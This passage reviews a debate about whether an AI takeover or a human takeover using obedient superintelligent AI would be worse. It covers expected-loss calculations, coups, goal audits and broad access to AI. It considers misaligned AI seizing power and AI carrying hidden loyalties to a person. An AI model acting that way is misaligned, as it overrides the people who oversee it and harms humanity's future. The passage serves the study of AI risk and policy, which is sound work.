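The main reason to prefer a human ruler is that a misaligned AI might want something with no value to people. Davidson doubts this because he thinks AI and humans naturally learn similar concepts, and developers will be trying to instill good goals. He is less confident about AI trained mostly on tasks that a computer can score, such as writing software. That training might instill drives like making steady progress and avoiding unnecessary work. An AI that ruled the world with those drives might waste much of the future, though Davidson would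 still expect it to create a lot of value.

### The case for the human ruler

When Davidson posted Forethought's note on LessWrong, many readers disagreed. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, thought the argument was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. The note compares how bad outcomes would be after a takeover, so Davidson asked whether Hubinger was talking about that or only about the chance of a takeover. Hubinger said he meant both, because the difficulty of alignment affects how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its values would be if it did.

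If Hubinger is right, severity and likelihood tend to rise together. Suppose that if alignment is easy, an AI takeover has a 5% chance of happening and would destroy half the value of the future, and that if alignment is hard, it has a 50% chance and would destroy all of it. The expected loss is then 20 times larger if alignment is hard (50% rather than 2.5%), although a takeover is only 10 times more likely. People who disagree about how hard alignment is should therefore disagree even more about priorities than about the likelihood of a takeover.

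Another reader argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction, because almost no competent human wants that. Most of what people want beyond food and safety involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared, so a human ruler would want to keep people alive.

Someone replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and if he could have replaced anyone with an AI, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. AIs might also make better company than people. The first reader answered that even then, survivors might eventually build a better world, whereas extinction is permanent.

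Several people similarly argued that the world could recover from a human ruler, who can die, change their mind or have kinder children. But others pointed out that superintelligent AI could help the ruler become immortal and guard against assassins, so this advantage could disappear fairly quickly. The argument about extinction is stronger, though Greenblatt estimates that only about a quarter of AI takeovers would lead to it.

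*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* makes a cautiously optimistic case for superintelligent AI that obeys one or a few people. It argues that people tend to become better in good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances. Kindness would also take almost no effort, since the ruler could order the AI to improve everyone's life. On this view, nearly any ruler who is even slightly more kind than cruel would be better than a misaligned AI.

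The post answers a collaborator, cousin_it, who expects terrible outcomes from such rule. In a related online debate, one commenter guessed that more than half of people are already malicious or would become corrupt with this much power, and that more than half of the rest would do enormous damage despite good intentions, which leaves less than a quarter who would rule well. Nobody has evidence about rulers with comparable power, so these guesses mostly express different views of human nature.

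One LessWrong reader pointed out that alignment work matters most when developers would otherwise narrowly fail. The nearly aligned AI in such a case may keep some human values, so preventing its takeover could do less good than preventing a takeover by a typical misaligned AI.

### Could preventing a coup do harm?

Davidson argued in *AI-enabled coups* that preventing a human takeover would deserve a lot of effort even if one were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter objected that a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen to humanity if it prevented an AI takeover by ending the race between developers.

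Suppose an AI takeover would lose 100% of the value of the future and a human takeover would lose 10%. If the chance of AI takeover is 30% without a human takeover, the expected loss is also 30%. A human takeover that removed this risk entirely would cut the loss to 10%, so preventing the human takeover would do net harm. The break-even point is a 10% chance of AI takeover, and the commenter expected most people who have thought a lot about AI risk to put the chance higher.

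The arithmetic is right, but the 30% is an average over all possible futures. As the commenter recognized, using it assumes that coups are no more common in futures that are safe from AI takeover. Finnveden rejected this assumption because he had argued that a successful coup suggests alignment worked. If the chance of AI takeover is only 5% in the futures where a coup would succeed, preventing the coup cuts the expected loss from 10% to 5%.

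Another participant expected reckless competition between countries to continue after a coup. Finnveden thought a country with a big lead could soon end that competition too, but agreed that his argument fails if the race is very close. A hard takeoff makes a big lead more likely, so a coup would have a better chance of ending the competition.

The commenter's calculation also counts only successful coups, but failed attempts can help a disobedient AI. In the earlier example, coup attempts raised the chance of a takeover by the first AI from 10% to 11.6%.

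Suppose that if neither a human nor the first AI takes over, a later AI does so with probability *q*, and that a successful coup prevents this. The expected losses are

with coup attempts = 0.116 + 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.724 × *q*

without coup attempts = 0.10 + 0.90 × *q*

The middle term in the first line is the 16% chance of a human takeover, counted at a tenth of the severity. Preventing coup attempts reduces the expected loss as long as *q* is below about 18%, rather than 10%. The commenter's objection could still hold if later developers are very careless, but the risk would have to be higher than the simple version suggests.

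A would-be dictator could find this reasoning attractive, because a high enough risk of AI takeover seems to justify seizing power for everyone's good. But they would have to know that the AI was obedient, and a high risk of AI takeover is a reason to doubt that.

### Do measures against coups also prevent AI takeover?

Davidson argues that most measures against coups also make AI takeover less likely, so there is usually no need to choose. His examples in *AI-enabled coups* include transparency about what AI can do and monitoring for suspicious behavior. He adds that the danger of a coup might persuade people to slow AI development if the evidence of misalignment is too weak to do so. A participant in the discussion gave another reason to expect both risks to fall together. Developers have more reason to race if winning could make someone ruler of the world and losing could leave them at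 a rival's mercy.

Finnveden was more cautious. He thought that anyone who considers human takeover only a tenth as bad as AI takeover should check how each measure affects the risk of AI takeover, because the effects will vary a lot.

Audits of an AI's goals support Davidson's claim, since they can uncover both misaligned goals and hidden loyalty to a person. Finnveden said it would be great if fear of coups led governments to demand more audits. Audits help less against a leader whose AI is openly obedient, since there is no hidden loyalty to find.

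Giving many people access to the most powerful AI is a harder case. Any one person would find it more difficult to dominate everyone else, but *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that broad access also worsens the risks of misalignment and misuse, and probably isn't worth it. The table below compares the two measures using invented probabilities. The last two columns show the expected loss as a percentage of the future's value, assuming that an AI takeover would lose all of it.

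| | AI takeover | Human takeover | Loss if human takeover is a tenth as bad | Loss if both are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 20% | 15% | 21.5% | 35% |
| Audits | 18% | 10% | 19% | 28% |
| Sharing the AI widely | 22% | 5% | 22.5% | 27% |

Audits reduce the expected loss in both columns, so people who disagree about which takeover would be worse can still support them. Sharing the AI widely is the worst of the three options if a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, but the best if the two are equally bad. With these numbers, sharing is better than doing nothing only if a human takeover is more than a fifth as bad.
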